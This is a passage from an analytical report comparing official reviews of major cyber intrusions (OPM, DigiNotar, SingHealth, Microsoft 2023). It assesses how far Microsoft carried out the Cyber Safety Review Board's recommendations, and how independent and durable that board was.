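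The committee also accused OPM of failing to preserve evidence. OPM had deleted everything on a device before returning it to CyTech, a security company that had demonstrated its software at the agency. The committee wrote that a preservation order was already in place, but by the committee's own dates, OPM returned the device on 20 August 2015, a day before the order. OPM should still have kept the data, because the committee had asked about CyTech's work in July.

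The committee judged that the breach represented "a failure of culture and leadership, not technology", and it had good evidence for this. OPM's inspector general, an internal watchdog, had warned about weak security for years. OPM also spent $7 million on cybersecurity in each of the fiscal years 2013, 2014 and 2015, and its 2015 spending was the lowest among the 24 agencies the committee listed. OPM is fairly small, but it held some of the government's most sensitive files. A case study by ODNI, the office that oversees the US intelligence agencies, likewise found that OPM lacked an effective management structure for IT security. The Cyber Safety Review Board gave no figures for Microsoft's security spending.

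Technology still mattered. According to Nextgov's *Congressional Probe Says OPM Hackers Arrived in 2012* (2016), 99 percent of users needed only a password to get into OPM's network, although the government had long required two-factor login. Investigators traced the first intruders back to July 2012, but OPM started logging traffic in and out of its background investigation system only in March 2014, so nobody will ever know everything hackers took in between.

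The House Committee on Oversight and Government Reform's first key finding was that the breach was preventable. In more detailed wording reported by Krebs on Security, the committee said only that basic controls and faster use of modern tools could have delayed, limited or possibly prevented the theft. This weaker claim seems right. Two-factor login would probably have stopped the hacker X2 in May 2014, when X2 was relying on a contractor's credentials, but it would have done less once X2 had a backdoor.

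The committee's Democrats disputed the report in *Cummings Releases Staff Memo on Cyber Attacks Against OPM* (2016). They argued that it neglected the weak security requirements for contractors and unfairly blamed Donna Seymour, OPM's chief information officer. They pointed out that OPM had caught the hackers with tools Seymour had deployed. They also noted that the committee's chairman, Jason Chaffetz, had publicly demanded her resignation before the investigation began, which is a serious problem for a report that blames leadership. The report's facts about logs, passwords and spending are safer to rely on because they don't depend on Chaffetz's view of Seymour.

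### DigiNotar: a supplier that nobody examined closely

A browser confirms that a website is genuine by checking its digital certificate, which must be signed by a company that browser makers trust. DigiNotar was one of these companies and also supplied certificates to the Dutch government. In the summer of 2011 an intruder broke into its systems and issued false certificates. Someone then used one for Google to intercept the traffic of Gmail users, mostly in Iran, which suggests but does not prove that a government was involved. As in the Microsoft intrusion, the intruder could sign things that other people's computers would accept as genuine.

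Two different bodies produced the main findings. Fox-IT, a Dutch security company, investigated the break-in itself. SiliconANGLE (2011) listed its early results:

- One administrator account could control all the certificate servers, and its password was easy to guess.
- The servers that faced the public ran outdated software.
- There was no antivirus program to catch the intruder's tools, many of which were common ones.
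- DigiNotar had no central or secure logs.

Fox-IT wrote in its *Interim Report* that its work so far had been fact-finding, and that it would draw no conclusions about how DigiNotar managed security.

The Dutch Safety Board examined the government's management rather than that of DigiNotar, which had gone bankrupt by the time the board reported in June 2012. The board investigates accidents and disasters of all kinds, and Dutch law allows its investigators to enter premises and demand information. It also decides for itself which incidents to investigate, as it explains in *Kwetsbaar door software* (2021), a later report on flaws in Citrix software, so it did not need a minister to refer the DigiNotar case.

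In *Investigation Diginotar*, the board said it examined the administrative and organisational processes that public bodies use to keep digital communication with citizens safe. The full report's title translates as "The DigiNotar incident: why digital safety too seldom reaches the boardroom table". According to the trade publication Computable, the report argued that the people who run public bodies are directly responsible for secure data exchange, but were far too distant from the problem and often could not do the job. As a result, it said, nobody discussed the problem at the top and staff got little direction.

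Another review, *De zaak 'DigiNotar'*, examined whether the government had acted adequately and found that the criteria for supervision were unclear. Everyone involved had relied on DigiNotar's auditor. The case shows what a compliance audit can miss, since the company kept its approval while an easily guessed password protected its most important servers.

The Dutch Safety Board's findings explain why the government depended on a weak supplier and was unprepared when that supplier failed, but not how the intruder got in. Better informed officials might have chosen another supplier or had a replacement ready, but DigiNotar would still have managed its own passwords.

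DigiNotar made things worse by not disclosing the intrusion, which it detected on 19 July 2011. At the end of August it was still insisting that its government certificates were safe, but an outside review soon found that they were not. On 1 September DigiNotar changed the service that browsers use to check whether a certificate is still valid. According to Fox-IT, this effectively revoked all the remaining false certificates. Two days later, a director acting for the Dutch state took over DigiNotar's operations.

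### Log4j and Lapsus$

Neither of the Cyber Safety Review Board's first two reviews examined a state intrusion. The 2022 report covered a flaw in Log4j, software that programmers had built into a huge number of products. Many organisations could not tell which of their systems contained Log4j, so the main lesson was that companies need to know what software they run. The board expected unpatched copies to remain in use for a decade or longer.

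The 2023 report on Lapsus$ is more relevant to weight theft, even though Lapsus$ was a loosely organised group whose members included teenagers. Its victims included Microsoft, the chip designer Nvidia, and Okta, which manages logins for other companies. The group mostly got in by tricking or bribing employees and by taking over phone numbers to receive the login codes that companies sent by text message. It also broke into companies through their suppliers. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *2023 Year in Review* (2024) notes that Lapsus$ often used its access to one victim to break into others.

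If a group like Lapsus$ could defeat companies with large security budgets, a government could use the same methods with more patience. But the comparison is limited because Lapsus$ stole source code and other internal data, which many employees need for their work. Its success does not show that it could have reached a company's most closely guarded secrets. It also publicised its thefts, which a spy agency would not do.

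### Which causes recur

The table compares the Microsoft case with the three older ones. It leaves out the Log4j review because it covered a flaw rather than an intrusion, and the Lapsus$ review because it covered many separate break-ins.

| Cause | Microsoft, 2023 | SingHealth, 2018 | OPM, 2014–15 | DigiNotar, 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings not escalated or acted on | Not found | Yes: senior managers heard after four weeks | Yes: OPM neglected years of warnings from its inspector general | Not clear |
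| Old systems or known weaknesses left in place | Yes: a signing key two years past its retirement date | Yes: flaws from a 2017 test | Yes: password-only login | Yes: outdated software |
| Weak logging | Yes: no logs that could show the theft of the key | Not a key finding | Yes: no traffic logs for a crucial system until 2014 | Yes: no central or secure logs |
| Supplier or acquisition as entry point | Possibly: an acquired company | No: probably phishing | Yes: a contractor's credentials | No: DigiNotar was itself the supplier |
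| Unclear responsibility | Partly: developers assumed that shared code made a check | Yes: the owner left security to IHiS | Disputed: agency leaders or contract rules | Yes: officials relied on an auditor |
| Slow or misleading disclosure | Yes: a wrong explanation stood for six months | No: public announcement within two weeks of senior managers hearing | Yes, according to the committee's majority | Yes: silence, then false reassurance |

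The only cause that appears clearly in all four cases is that the organisation had left a weakness in place when it had good reason to fix it. None of the intrusions depended entirely on a brilliant new technique, although the SingHealth hackers used customised malware and Microsoft still cannot explain how it lost its key.

Weak logging and poor disclosure both appear in the same three of the four cases. Microsoft, OPM and DigiNotar all gave the public a more reassuring account than the facts justified. The two problems are plausibly connected, because an organisation without good logs cannot quickly establish what happened, and outsiders cannot easily contradict what it says. With only four cases, though, the overlap could be a coincidence, and poor logs do not excuse DigiNotar's silence about an intrusion it knew of.

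Failure to escalate is less common than the SingHealth inquiry might suggest. In the Microsoft case, State Department staff promptly followed up an alert even though it had been wrong before. The SingHealth manager, in a similar position, waited, partly because a false alarm would have been embarrassing. The signs were ambiguous in both cases, so the different responses probably came from how each organisation treated people who raised the alarm.

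Suppliers mattered in every case, but OPM is the only one where investigators established that hackers got in through a supplier. The more common problem was that organizations relied on suppliers whose security they could not judge. SingHealth could not judge the security of IHiS, the Dutch government could not judge DigiNotar's, and Microsoft's customers could not see that an old key still worked.

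None of the four inquiries found that a malicious employee was responsible. This is weak evidence about insider threat in general, because all four inquiries followed attacks by outside hackers, and Lapsus$ did pay insiders for access.

The table's categories are also broad, and a broad enough category will fit almost any breach. "Old systems or known weaknesses", for example, covers a forgotten key, missing software updates and a login rule that an agency had ignored for years.

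### What the reviewed cases leave out

Official inquiries examine a small and unusual sample of intrusions. An intrusion can be reviewed only if someone detects it, and it usually has to matter politically. Singapore's minister cited the scale of the theft and the targeting of the prime minister among the reasons for convening the committee. The Microsoft hackers had read a cabinet secretary's email, the OPM hackers had taken the files of people with security clearances, and the DigiNotar intruder had undermined the Dutch government's websites. A company that stops an attack or quietly loses a trade secret is unlikely to get such an inquiry.

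The reviews also lack a comparison group of organisations that similar hackers attacked without success, so it is hard to tell a cause of breaches from something that is simply common. If 90 percent of large organisations had a known weakness that they should have fixed, and this made no difference to who gets breached, there would still be about a two in three chance that all four organisations in the table had such a weakness (0.9⁴ ≈ 0.66). Its presence in every case is therefore weaker evidence that it causes breaches than it looks.

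The Cyber Safety Review Board came closest when it questioned Microsoft's rivals, but it compared their defences without comparing how well those defences worked. It did not establish whether the group that broke into Microsoft had tried the same attack on the rivals in 2023 and failed.

Investigators can avoid part of this problem by tracing the steps within a single case. They don't need a sample of companies to see that a forged token would have failed if Microsoft had retired the key, or that a stolen password would not have been enough if OPM had required a second proof of identity. This reasoning shows that a measure would have blocked one route, but not that the hackers would have given up. The hackers in the Microsoft case went straight back to phishing after the company revoked the key.

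Relying on detected intrusions also makes defenders look more successful than they were. If OPM had never found Hacker X2, an inquiry into the events of 2014 could have studied only X1. It would have reported that OPM learned of the intrusion, watched X1 for two months and expelled X1 before the background files were stolen, and it would have missed that X2 was about to steal them.

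## Which recommendations were carried out

In June 2024, Brad Smith told the House Committee on Homeland Security that Microsoft was acting on all sixteen of the Cyber Safety Review Board's recommendations that applied to it. The company has since published four progress reports, which suggest that it has rebuilt much of the login system that failed in 2023. Nearly all of this evidence comes from Microsoft. It is often unclear whether the government and other cloud providers carried out the recommendations addressed to them.

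### The Secure Future Initiative

Microsoft made most of its changes through the Secure Future Initiative, which it launched in November 2023. According to Smith's written testimony, Microsoft expanded the initiative in January 2024 after the Russian intrusion, and again in March after the board's report. Some reforms were therefore under way before the board recommended them.

Smith wrote that Microsoft had devoted the equivalent of 34,000 full-time engineers to the initiative, which would be about 15 percent of its workforce. Microsoft's second progress report, *Securing our future* (2025), put the effort at 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. That is enormous if Microsoft counted fairly, but it doesn't measure what the work achieved.

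In its progress reports, Microsoft rates its progress on 28 objectives that it set for itself. In April 2025, it rated five as nearing completion and eleven more as having made significant progress. Microsoft's *November 2025 SFI Progress Report* (2025) lists five as nearing completion and twelve as having made significant progress. Microsoft's *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) lists three as having reached their target, three as nearing completion and twelve as having made significant progress. The total across these categories rose from 16 to 18 in fifteen months. If there are still 28 objectives, ten have yet to make what Microsoft considers significant progress.

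The ratings, which make progress look slow, are a poor guide to speed. Microsoft assigns them itself and sometimes changes the objectives, so an objective can keep the same rating while the work behind it grows. The objectives also don't match the board's recommendations one for one. Smith said that Microsoft had mapped all sixteen recommendations onto the initiative, but outsiders have to work out for themselves what became of each one.

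### Keys and tokens

The most important change was to the signing keys. In September 2024, Microsoft announced that it had moved the keys for its consumer and business login systems into specially protected hardware and software, with automatic rotation. This addresses the failure that left a key from 2016 working in 2023. TechTarget's *Microsoft issues first Secure Future Initiative report* noted that Microsoft was still investigating how the hackers had obtained that key, so the company was strengthening its defences without knowing which of them had failed.

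Microsoft later added protections in response to work by its red team, the staff who attack its systems to find weaknesses. It also moved the consumer signing service onto "confidential" virtual machines, which are designed to hide data from the rest of the system while processing it. Microsoft reported in a progress summary that by November 2025 it had also moved about 95 percent of the machines that sign business tokens.

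Microsoft's statements cover the board's eight recommended mechanisms unevenly:

- **Automatic rotation and isolated storage:** Microsoft says both are in place for its main token-signing keys.
- **Shared code for checking tokens:** Standard code checked more than 94 percent of business login tokens within Microsoft by November 2025.
- **Checking tokens against a record:** Microsoft claims "high coverage for critical tokens" but gives no percentage.
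- **Separate keys for customers:** Microsoft has divided up "many key types", which may fall well short of a key for each customer.
- **Secret data in tokens:** Smith said in June 2024 that Microsoft was adding this, along with alerts wherever its systems check tokens.
- **Binding tokens to a session and linking them in logs:** None of Microsoft's seven identity objectives specifically mentions either.

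If the first of these works as described, the 2023 attack would fail today because the stolen key would have expired years earlier. But the remaining gaps matter, because the hackers needed only one service that checked tokens incorrectly, and nobody outside Microsoft can tell which services the last 6 percent of tokens belong to.

### Logs, acquisitions and disclosure

Free logging is the easiest change to verify because customers can see whether they have the logs. At the June 2024 hearing, Representative Troy Carter said Microsoft had announced free logs in the summer of 2023 and made them available to all federal customers in February 2024. Both steps came before the board's report. According to the House hearing record, Smith said Microsoft now kept logs for six months, at no extra cost, for customers on all three levels of its business service. He wished the company had moved faster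 and said it had focused on the cost of storing the logs.

It is harder to judge whether Microsoft carried out the recommendation on its own logs. By November 2025, 72 percent of its services fully complied with its standard logging format, and six of its seven main categories of log met its minimum retention standards. Microsoft aims to keep security logs for at least two years, but for signing keys the board asked for logs covering the whole life of a key and at least two years after it expires. The difference would be small for a key that lasts a month but large for one that stays in use for seven years.

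In response to the criticism over the acquired company's compromised laptop, Smith told the committee that a new deputy security chief would work only on integrating acquisitions. This gives someone clear responsibility, but doesn't show that Microsoft now detects such compromises.

The board wanted cloud providers to publish all vulnerabilities, including those that customers don't need to fix. Microsoft reported in November 2025 that it had published 1,096 vulnerabilities since January, including 53 cloud vulnerabilities that required no action. This is progress towards what the board wanted, but Microsoft did not say how many such flaws it had found, so outsiders can't tell whether 53 is nearly all of them or a small part. Microsoft also says it has standardised how it communicates about incidents, but a better test will be whether it promptly corrects a mistake that embarrasses it.

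### New features and executive pay

In May 2024, a month after the board suggested putting off new features, Satya Nadella, the chief executive, told employees to "do security" if they had to choose between security and another priority. Smith told the committee that the company had moved people to security work and that some other work might have slowed or stopped, but he was not aware of any change to its revenue projections.

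Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* was sceptical of the company's claims for the initiative because Microsoft had kept developing its main software, whereas it halted development after Bill Gates's 2002 instruction. The comparison is fair, although the board never asked for a complete halt. Microsoft's handling of Recall, a feature designed to store regular snapshots of a user's screen, was mixed. Microsoft announced it within weeks of Nadella's message, and security researchers quickly criticised it. Before release, the company turned it off by default and added encryption. A company that put security first would probably have made these changes before the announcement.

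On 12 June 2024, the day before the hearing, Microsoft's board decided that security would determine one third of the individual performance part of its 16 most senior executives' bonuses. An independent third party would also assess the company's progress, and every employee would discuss security with a manager twice a year.

That one-third share applied to a fairly small part of Nadella's pay. In its 2025 proxy statement, a formal filing to shareholders, Microsoft reported that security counted for 10 percent of his annual cash bonus. The directors scored his security performance at 140 percent of target, out of a possible 200, which made it worth about $1.05 million of his $9.56 million bonus. His stock award, with a target of $50 million, depended on four measures of revenue growth, with an adjustment for shareholder returns, and none of the measures concerned security. A security score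 of zero would have cost him less than 2 percent of his total pay, if the stock is counted at its target value.

This understates the incentive somewhat. A disastrous breach could hurt revenue and the share price, and the directors can reduce pay at their discretion. But they judged Nadella partly on effort, such as help for rural hospitals and the number of engineers assigned to security. They did not cite any findings by the independent assessor in their published explanation of the score.

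### Recommendations to government and the wider industry

The board recommended that CISA check the major cloud providers every year and publish the results, which would make outsiders less dependent on Microsoft's word. It is unclear whether CISA ever began these checks. Smith invited the agency to Microsoft's headquarters for a detailed technical briefing, but a private briefing would not let customers compare providers. The board also wanted Microsoft to publish a detailed plan with deadlines, but Smith was cautious about this because the Russians could read it too. Microsoft's November 2025 summary of its objectives gave no completion dates.

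It is also unclear whether FedRAMP has created the board's proposed special reviews of cloud services after major incidents, or has re-examined its older authorisations. Special reviews would be particularly useful because government experts could examine a provider's defences and make any further authorisation depend on what they found.

NIST, the US standards agency, added a control covering login providers, keys and tokens to its catalogue in November 2023, before the board finished its report. It issued another update in August 2025, mainly about software patches. NIST therefore continued its small updates, as the board encouraged, but this does not show that it adopted the board's specific proposals on cloud login systems.

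The board wanted a CISA-led group to agree a minimum logging standard for all cloud providers. Microsoft's decision to provide free logs does not bind its competitors, and it is unclear whether the group ever agreed a standard. The proposed emergency alert for victims also needed several organisations to act together. Smith supported it but said it would require help from Congress, CISA, phone makers and telecommunications companies.

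Even completed reforms may not last. CSC 2.0, which continues the work of a commission that Congress created to improve national cyber defence, tracks a different set of recommendations. In its 2025 annual report, CSC 2.0 (2026) found that nearly a quarter of the recommendations the government had fully implemented had since lost that status. It blamed cuts and the lack of stable leadership at agencies including CISA and the Commerce Department. NIST is part of the Commerce Department, so the two agencies that the board relied on most, CISA and NIST, were both affected.

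The table groups the board's recommendations and adds two older cases for contrast. "Unclear" means the evidence does not establish whether a recommendation was carried out.

| Recommendation | Status | Evidence | Who vouches for it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Public reform plan and accountable leaders | Partly done | Four progress reports and security-linked bonuses, but few deadlines | Microsoft; the pay terms are in a formal filing |
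| 2. Consider giving features lower priority | Partly done | Staff moved to security work, with no general halt | Microsoft, with outside criticism |
| 3. Make customers' security a business priority | Unclear | Too broad to verify | Microsoft |
| 4. Free security logs | Done by Microsoft | Six months of logs for business customers | Microsoft; customers can check |
| 5. Log access to keys and keep the records | Partly done | Two-year objective; six of seven log categories meet minimum standards | Microsoft alone |
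| 6. Redesign login systems | Partly done | Protected keys and automatic rotation; less detail on other mechanisms | Microsoft alone |
| 7. Annual public checks by CISA | Unclear | Microsoft's invitation to a private briefing is not a public check | No one |
| 8, 25. Updated federal security controls | 25 done in part; 8 unclear | NIST continued to issue updates | Public NIST catalogue |
| 9. Check acquired companies | Partly done by Microsoft | New official responsible for acquisitions | Microsoft alone |
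| 10. Common standard for free logs | Unclear | Microsoft's own logs do not establish an industry standard | No one |
| 11–13. Newer identity standards | Unclear | Microsoft's objectives do not settle what the industry adopted | No one |
| 14. Report state intrusions to government | Unclear | Outsiders cannot see private reports | No one |
| 15–16. Candour and prompt corrections | Unclear | New procedures, but no comparable test | Microsoft alone |
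| 17. Disclose all vulnerabilities | Partly done by Microsoft | 53 no-action cloud flaws published in 2025, with no total for comparison | Public disclosures |
| 18–20. Better alerts and help for victims | Unclear | Microsoft supported a national alert | Microsoft |
| 21–24. Stronger FedRAMP oversight | Unclear | No confirmed special review | No one |
| SingHealth: sixteen recommendations | Accepted; completion unclear | Government acceptance, fines and staff changes | Singapore's government |
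| Lapsus$: stronger action on phone-number theft | Partly done | New federal rules for phone companies | Public rules |

### Two cases with stronger powers

Singapore's government accepted the SingHealth committee's recommendations in January 2019. That month, the country's data protection regulator fined IHiS, the company that ran the patient database, S$750,000 and SingHealth S$250,000. IHiS dismissed two employees, including the manager who had held back from reporting the attack, and imposed financial penalties on senior executives. The government ultimately controlled both organisations and could order them to change, whereas no US agency could order Microsoft to change based on the board's report.

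It is unclear whether the punishments improved security. The committee had found that fear discouraged staff from raising the alarm, and dismissing people could increase that fear. IHiS also commended three employees who had acted diligently, which may have helped.

In its Lapsus$ review, the Cyber Safety Review Board urged the Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates phone companies, to do more to stop hackers taking over phone numbers. In November 2023, a few months after the review, the FCC adopted rules requiring mobile carriers to verify customers securely before moving a number to another device or carrier. Because they came from a regulator, these rules apply to a whole industry and have the force of law, unlike the board's advice to Microsoft. But the FCC had proposed such rules in 2021, so the board deserves at most part of the credit.

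### What later security failures show

In July 2025, hackers broke into SharePoint servers, which organisations use to store and share documents. Microsoft linked some of the attacks to Chinese state groups. It had already released a patch for related flaws, but it was incomplete and attackers found a way around it. The attackers also stole cryptographic keys from the servers, so a customer who installed the final patch but did not replace the keys could remain exposed. A similar problem had arisen in 2023.

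These attacks are evidence against the broad claim that Microsoft had made all its products much safer. The incomplete patch is stronger evidence than the original SharePoint flaw, because by then Microsoft knew where the problem was. The attacks do not show that Microsoft's reform of its login system failed, because they affected servers that customers ran themselves, not Microsoft's cloud version of SharePoint, and did not use the stolen consumer key or the flaw in checking tokens.

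Neither a new breach nor a quiet period can settle whether a reform worked. Suppose successful reform would cut the yearly chance of a serious breach from 40 to 20 percent. Over two years, a reformed company would still have a 36 percent chance of at least one breach (1 − 0.8²), compared with 64 percent for an unreformed one (1 − 0.6²). Someone who initially gave even odds that the reform had worked should lower that estimate to 36 percent after a breach, or raise it to 64 percent after two years without one. These numbers are invented, but the conclusion holds for any plausible figures.

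Also that month, ProPublica reported that Microsoft used engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department computer systems. American "digital escorts" with security clearances entered the engineers' commands, but often lacked the technical skill to recognise a malicious one. Microsoft said within days that it would stop using China-based engineers for this work, but maintained that the arrangement had followed government rules.

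The arrangement is better evidence about security culture than the SharePoint attacks, because Microsoft had chosen to accept the risk and ended the practice only after it became public, though there was no public evidence that anyone had used it to spy on the Defense Department. By then, the Secure Future Initiative had been running for more than a year and a half. Thirteen months earlier, the committee's chairman, Mark Green, had asked Smith how Microsoft made sure that hackers could not exploit its presence in China. Smith talked about having clear limits and being willing to refuse requests. He also said Microsoft was reducing its engineering team in China and had offered 700 or 800 people the chance to move out of the country, but he did not mention the Defense Department work in that exchange.

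### Why adoption is not the same as security

Microsoft reports in *Securing our future* (2026) that the share of its users and devices with strong login protection rose from 99.6 percent in November 2025 to 99.97 percent in July 2026. It has also increased its active alerts for suspicious behaviour from more than 250 to more than 350, and reports that over 99 percent of full-time employees have completed mandatory training.

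These numbers measure how widely Microsoft has applied its controls, which is useful but incomplete because attackers look for gaps in those controls. The 2023 intrusion depended on one old key and one faulty check, which would hardly have shown up in a company-wide percentage. An increase in alerts could mean that detection has improved or only that staff have more alerts to ignore. Completing a training course shows little about what an employee would do when the secure choice might make them miss a deadline.

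A few figures come closer to measuring results. Microsoft reported a 72 percent success rate in its programme to deal with serious cloud vulnerabilities more quickly. The figure is believable partly because it is unflattering. More informative measures would be how often the red team can steal a key or forge a token, how long defenders take to notice, and whether both are improving. Publishing these tests in full would reveal weaknesses, but an outside body could confirm the results without releasing the details.

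Joyce wrote that he had seen "significant effort" by Microsoft to remove old technology and improve basic security. His opinion deserves some weight because he sat on the board that criticised the company. However, his article is dated April 2024, before most of the progress described above, and he was commenting on Microsoft's effort rather than its results.

### What drove adoption

The intrusions themselves probably mattered most at first. Microsoft announced free logs and began internal reforms in the summer of 2023, before the board started its review, and expanded the reforms after the Russian intrusion. The Chinese intrusion also embarrassed Microsoft publicly, so it is hard to separate the effect of the damage from that of the publicity.

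The board's report seems to have had more effect on the reforms of culture and management. Smith wrote that Microsoft had spent the two months before the hearing reviewing its security culture, and that the bonuses would depend partly on carrying out the board's recommendations. The congressional hearing then acted as a deadline. Microsoft had announced in May that it would tie pay to security, but its directors settled the details the day before Smith testified. He acknowledged that they normally made such decisions in July or August.

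Customers put limited pressure on Microsoft. Smith said he met about 25 government and corporate customers in Stockholm who asked tough questions but did not want to switch to a competitor. His account suits Microsoft, but it is plausible because replacing the software that a whole organisation uses is expensive and disruptive. He also estimated that governments supplied less than 10 percent of Microsoft's worldwide revenue. Members of Congress had complained for years about Microsoft charging extra for logs, but the company changed its policy only after the 2023 intrusion made the consequences obvious.

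The board could not order Microsoft to do anything, so law had little direct effect on which recommendations were carried out. The recommendations that advanced furthest were mostly ones that Microsoft could carry out alone and that did not threaten its growth. Free logs were an exception because they cost the company money. Proposals that required public deadlines, cooperation between competitors or continued work by government agencies have made much less progress.

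## How independent and durable the boards have been

The Cyber Safety Review Board had no power to demand documents when it wrote its harsh report on Microsoft. Its members all had other jobs, several of them at technology companies. The Department of Homeland Security could dismiss them at any time and did so nine months after the report came out. The board had by then still not reviewed the intrusion that President Biden created it to examine.

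### Who controlled the board

Biden set up the board by executive order, which limited it. A president cannot grant subpoena power or money that Congress has not approved, as ProPublica explained in July 2024. CISA managed and funded the board, and CISA's director appointed its members, according to MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology. The charter allowed up to 20 members, and in mid-2024 the board had 15 volunteer members, eight from government agencies and seven from the private sector. The chair, Rob Silvers, was an undersecretary at the Department of Homeland Security, and the deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was a Google executive.

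The president or the secretary of homeland security could convene the board. DFRLab's *Future-Proofing the Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), a paper from a research group at the Atlantic Council think tank, adds that the board was meant to convene whenever the government formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group, its emergency team for the most serious incidents. Finished reports went to CISA's director, then the secretary, then the president, before the public got an unclassified version.

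The department could therefore influence the board without editing its reports, because it chose the members and the incidents they reviewed. The executive order gave little guidance on choosing incidents beyond calling for reviews of "significant" ones. Jeff Greene led the White House team that drafted the order and later joined the board. Greene (2025), in *What's Next for the Cyber Safety Review Board?*, wrote that the drafters should have set much clearer standards for choosing cases. He thought their biggest mistake was perhaps tying the board so closely to CISA that companies saw the two as one.

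### The SolarWinds review that never happened

Biden's order required the board to start with SolarWinds, the Russian campaign that had reached the Treasury and the agency in charge of US nuclear weapons. The incident also met the charter's test, because the government had formed a Cyber Unified Coordination Group for it. But when the board began work in early 2022, Secretary Alejandro Mayorkas and CISA's director, Jen Easterly, asked it to review the Log4j flaw instead.

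Silvers told ProPublica that government and industry had already "closely studied" SolarWinds, and that the department wanted the board to work on cases where there was more to learn. He also said the White House had agreed to the change. The department later said the order's 90-day deadline for a SolarWinds review had been impossible to meet.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, did not accept this at first. Its draft report found that the board had failed to carry out the order and recommended that the department direct it to review SolarWinds. The department objected that this would duplicate earlier work and asked the GAO to mark the recommendation as implemented. The GAO agreed in its final report in April 2024, accepting the board's Log4j report and a secret 2021 review by the National Security Council in place of the missing review.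 The Log4j report mentions SolarWinds only once outside its footnotes. The GAO had not seen the secret review and relied on interviews with people who had contributed to it.

That is a strange way to conclude that a review took place. The board was meant to tell the public what had gone wrong. Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, told ProPublica that a secret report cannot do that.

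It is unclear why the department avoided the case. Senator Ron Wyden suspects that a review would have forced the board to document serious negligence by the government, whose defences had missed the hackers. DFRLab mentions another theory, that a board without subpoena power could not have investigated such a prominent attack. The official explanation may also be partly true, because Log4j was an emergency. But others had not studied SolarWinds as closely as Silvers suggested. According to ProPublica, no public government report examined the flaw in a Microsoft product that the hackers exploited and the company had declined to fix. The GAO studied SolarWinds in 2022 but did not speak to Microsoft.

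Wyden has also said that real oversight might have prevented the 2023 Microsoft intrusion. The department replied that the two incidents were quite different and that a SolarWinds review would not necessarily have found the later problems. A SolarWinds review probably would not have led directly to a forgotten consumer signing key. It could still have helped if it had pushed Microsoft to re-examine all of its login systems, because retiring that key at any time before May 2023 would have prevented the intrusion. Nobody can know whether Microsoft would have done such a broad re-examination.

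Some critics came to see a case for starting with something easier. Tarah Wheeler runs a security company and worked with Knake and Shostack on the 2021 study of how to adapt aviation reviews to cyber incidents. In *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents* (2023), she complained that the board had skipped SolarWinds, the case it was meant to begin with. By January 2024 she had partly changed her mind. In *Written Testimony for The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024), she compared the Log4j review to a proof of concept, a simple trial that engineers run before attempting something harder. This is a good defence of the board's first choice, but not of its second, when it passed over SolarWinds again and reviewed Lapsus$.

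### Executives who judge their competitors

A department spokesperson told ProPublica that members had to step aside if a review covered "their employers' products or those of competitors", or if they had a financial interest in it. Taken literally, this rule would bar almost any executive of a large technology company from a review of another. Three private-sector members, including Adkins, recused themselves from the Microsoft review. Two officials from the White House's cyber office and one from the FBI also recused themselves, and the department declined to say why.

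The rule addresses part of Brad Smith's complaint that Microsoft's competitors sat on the board. But while the two agencies sent substitutes for their officials, ProPublica mentions none for the executives. If nobody replaced the executives, their recusals left the board with less technical knowledge and gave government officials a larger share of the votes. Greene wrote that recusals were frequent and that the board could bring in outside experts for a review but could not easily give them a vote. He proposed letting the board appoint temporary voting members.

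Investigating phone companies would have raised the same difficulty as investigating Microsoft. In early 2024 the board's industry members included someone from Verizon, one of the largest US phone companies, and by the end of the year the board was preparing to investigate intrusions into phone networks.

Speakers argued about these conflicts at a January 2024 hearing, recorded in the Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs' *The Cyber Safety Review Board* (2024). Wheeler said that if the NTSB worked the same way, the head of the aviation regulator, Boeing's chief pilot and an airline executive would investigate plane crashes. She wanted a separate agency with full-time investigators. Trey Herr, who studies cyber policy at the Atlantic Council, thought a board with no possible conflicts would know too little about the systems it reviewed to do meaningful work. He suggested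 a core of full-time members, joined by others still working in the field, and a way to replace anyone who stepped aside.

Silvers later defended the volunteer model to ProPublica, saying a new agency would be very expensive, take many years to build, and compete with the rest of the government for scarce security experts. His point about talent is serious, but volunteers with demanding jobs have limited time for reviews, and the board completed three in about three years.

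### The argument over subpoenas

The Senate witnesses disagreed less about subpoenas than it first appears. Wheeler thought the existing board "absolutely should not have subpoena power", because a company could use it against a competitor, or a government official could use it as a back door to regulation. She wanted an independent board to have the power, though she expected such a board would rarely need it. She said the real answers about an incident are often about three layers deeper than the information the existing board was receiving, as far as she knew.

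John Miller spoke for the Information Technology Industry Council, whose 80 members include Microsoft, Google and Amazon. He shared Wheeler's worry about competitors. He also argued that CISA relies on companies to cooperate, and that subpoenas from a board housed at CISA could make them wary of the agency. Finally, he thought it was too early to say that the board needed more, because CISA was still writing rules under a 2022 law that requires companies to report certain incidents.

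Herr answered that an incident report and an investigation are different things. He compared the reports to the labels on folder tabs, and the board's work to the pages inside. That seems right, because a company might report within days that someone stole a signing key, but investigators could need months to work out why the key still worked.

Miller also wanted legal protection for what companies told the board. His members strongly believed that Congress should exempt it from public records requests and keep it out of lawsuits and enforcement cases. As a trade group, the council had an obvious interest in this, but the NTSB's experience supports a version of it, since federal law keeps that board's reports out of civil suits for damages. Wheeler worried more about secrecy. She said board members had told her they could not discuss a review even after it was over, and she wanted intelligence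 agencies to declassify any information before the board relied on it.

Another criticism at the hearing was that the board had been too timid. In her written testimony, Wheeler said it seemed to choose only uncontroversial topics with remedies everyone already knew. She compared its conclusions to finding that a plane had crashed because the pilot flew it into the ground. CyberScoop reported that researchers generally welcomed the board but questioned the quality of its first two reviews. DFRLab thought the board had also moved too fast on Log4j, because four months after the board's report, CISA revealed that hackers had used the flaw to break into a federal agency.

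The Microsoft report, published less than three months after the hearing, weakened much of this criticism. It was controversial and not obvious, though the same part-time board wrote it with the same limited powers. Greene credits it with prompting Microsoft's chief executive to tell employees to put security first. The two earlier reports may have been bland partly because they covered a piece of free software and a gang of young extortionists, so the board had no large company to hold responsible.

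### Salt Typhoon and the end of the board

In 2024 the US government discovered that Salt Typhoon, a Chinese hacking group, had broken into at least nine major American telecommunications companies and targeted Donald Trump, JD Vance and associates of Kamala Harris. In December the board announced that it would examine these intrusions next, according to The Record's *Senators call on Trump admin to reinstate cyber review board*.

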